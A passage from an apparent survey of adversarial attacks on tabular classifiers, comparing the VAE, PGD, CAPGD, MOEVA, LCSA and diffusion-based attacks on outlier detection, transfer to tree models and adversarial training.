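|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 70.2 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| LCLD | 58.1 | 59.4 | 21.3 | 49.6 | 26.5 | 10.3 |
| CTU | 98.3 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| WIDS | 90.4 | 92.7 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 60.6 | 33.7 |
| Malware | 75.4 | 55.3 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 48.3 | 23.2 |

The forest flagged Adv-VAE's samples more often than PGD's on two datasets and less often on three. It flagged Adv-VAE's samples more often than CaFA's and MOEVA's on all five, although neither of those attacks uses a generative model.

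The VAE attack had looked far better in 2025, when a test in its own latent space classed at most 18% of its successful phishing samples as outliers, compared with all of PGD's. With a detector that doesn't use the VAE, the gap on phishing addresses shrinks to 48% against 70%. The two studies differ in other ways, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if the latent-space test had favoured the VAE attack.

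The study doesn't give the rate at which the forest flags unaltered rows, so it is unclear how much of each figure is due to the attack. On the botnet data, attackers start from malicious connections, which make up only 0.7% of the dataset. The forest could well flag many of those even unaltered.

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that an Isolation Forest is good at finding distant outliers but may be less sensitive to subtle inconsistencies. For example, a row with an average transaction of 205 and a maximum of 200 is impossible, but random splits would rarely separate it from ordinary rows.

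They propose comparing an altered row only with real rows from the class that the classifier predicts. If a bank's classifier approves a forged application, the detector would check whether it looks like other approved applications. The predicted class is the only label the bank has at that point. Itzhakev and colleagues also anticipated part of LCSA's ripple. When their attack changes a column such as height or weight, a regression model updates the columns that depend on it, such as body mass index. But the user has to know which columns depend on each other, whereas LCSA tries to learn these dependencies.

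### Transfer to tree models

Adv-VAE did better when Zhou and colleagues tested its samples on other classifiers. They made phishing samples against TabNet and submitted them to two boosted-tree classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM. The table shows percentage accuracy, including TabNet's under the same L2 budget.

| Attack | TabNet | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
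| PGD | 47.5 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| CaFA | 28.1 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| CAPGD | 20.5 | 51.2 | 64.5 |
| Adv-VAE | 40.2 | 49.4 | 52.8 |
| MOEVA | 67.8 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| LCSA | 6.8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |

CAPGD was much stronger than Adv-VAE against TabNet, but slightly weaker against XGBoost and clearly weaker against LightGBM. Samples that rely on one network's gradient may exploit weaknesses particular to that network. A latent step changes several related columns together, and its effect may transfer more easily to trees because they often depend on combinations of columns. Zhou and colleagues give a similar reason for LCSA's success.

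Reconstruction error could also explain the VAE's good result. A decoder that slightly shifts dozens of columns will push some of them across the trees' thresholds, which would lower XGBoost's accuracy even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Oddly, the MOEVA samples, supposedly made against TabNet, lowered TabNet's accuracy by 26 points and XGBoost's by 60. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it may have attacked XGBoost directly. Direct search can do more damage than these transfers, as Djilani and colleagues had found on the same data, though without a structural budget.

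The tree test covers one dataset and one source network. Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer between neural networks on all five datasets, but left out Adv-VAE.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on altered rows with their correct labels. Zhou and colleagues did this with LCSA's samples and then attacked the new classifiers. For TabTransformer on phishing addresses, the percentage accuracies were:

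| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 91.5 |
| PGD | 34.7 | 89.3 |
| Adv-VAE | 28.4 | 88.1 |
| CaFA | 17.2 | 85.4 |
| CAPGD | 11.3 | 86.7 |
| MOEVA | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| LCSA | 2.1 | 88.9 |

The defence also worked against attacks not seen in training. Across all 25 pairs of dataset and network, it lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1 points, and Adv-VAE then lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points. The largest remaining drop was 11.4 points, when CaFA attacked TabNet on the intensive care data.

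The defence results call for caution because the order of the attacks changed. Before the defence, MOEVA was much weaker than the gradient attacks on phishing addresses, but afterwards it was the strongest attack on all five networks. The training may partly have made gradients less useful without removing the weak points, which a gradient-free search can still find. TabICL had looked robust in the same way until Djilani and colleagues followed CAPGD with MOEVA. Since MOEVA performed poorly throughout this study, a longer search might break the defended classifiers more often.

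### Other attacks since the VAE method

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison independently yet. Most other recent attacks don't use VAEs. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, so it also works on tree models. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compares such attacks after adding constraints for tabular data. HopSkipJump found about four times as many adversarial samples as the older Boundary Attack, but its samples were further from the original rows. The thesis *T-LARA* proposes using language-model agents to alter rows at low cost while respecting the domain's rules.

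Diffusion models are the most obvious replacement for a VAE. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) used one to disguise network traffic. They first find columns that depend little on the others, 30 out of 77 in one dataset. The attack adds noise to a real row until only noise is left, then removes the noise step by step. After each removal step, it changes the chosen columns to fool the classifier, using FGSM, PGD or a similar method. They report success rates up to 29.93% higher than with the same methods without diffusion, and the samples were harder for two detectors to recognise.

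This attack works directly on the columns, and no attack appears to exist yet that searches the latent space of a diffusion model for tables. It also makes the reconstruction problem worse, because a row that has become pure noise retains almost nothing of the original, while a VAE's code at least describes it. The finished record may look like normal traffic because it no longer describes the attack it started from. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) also steers a diffusion model away from values that a detector associates with attacks, using mobile-network data, but it does so to synthesise attack data and train better detectors.
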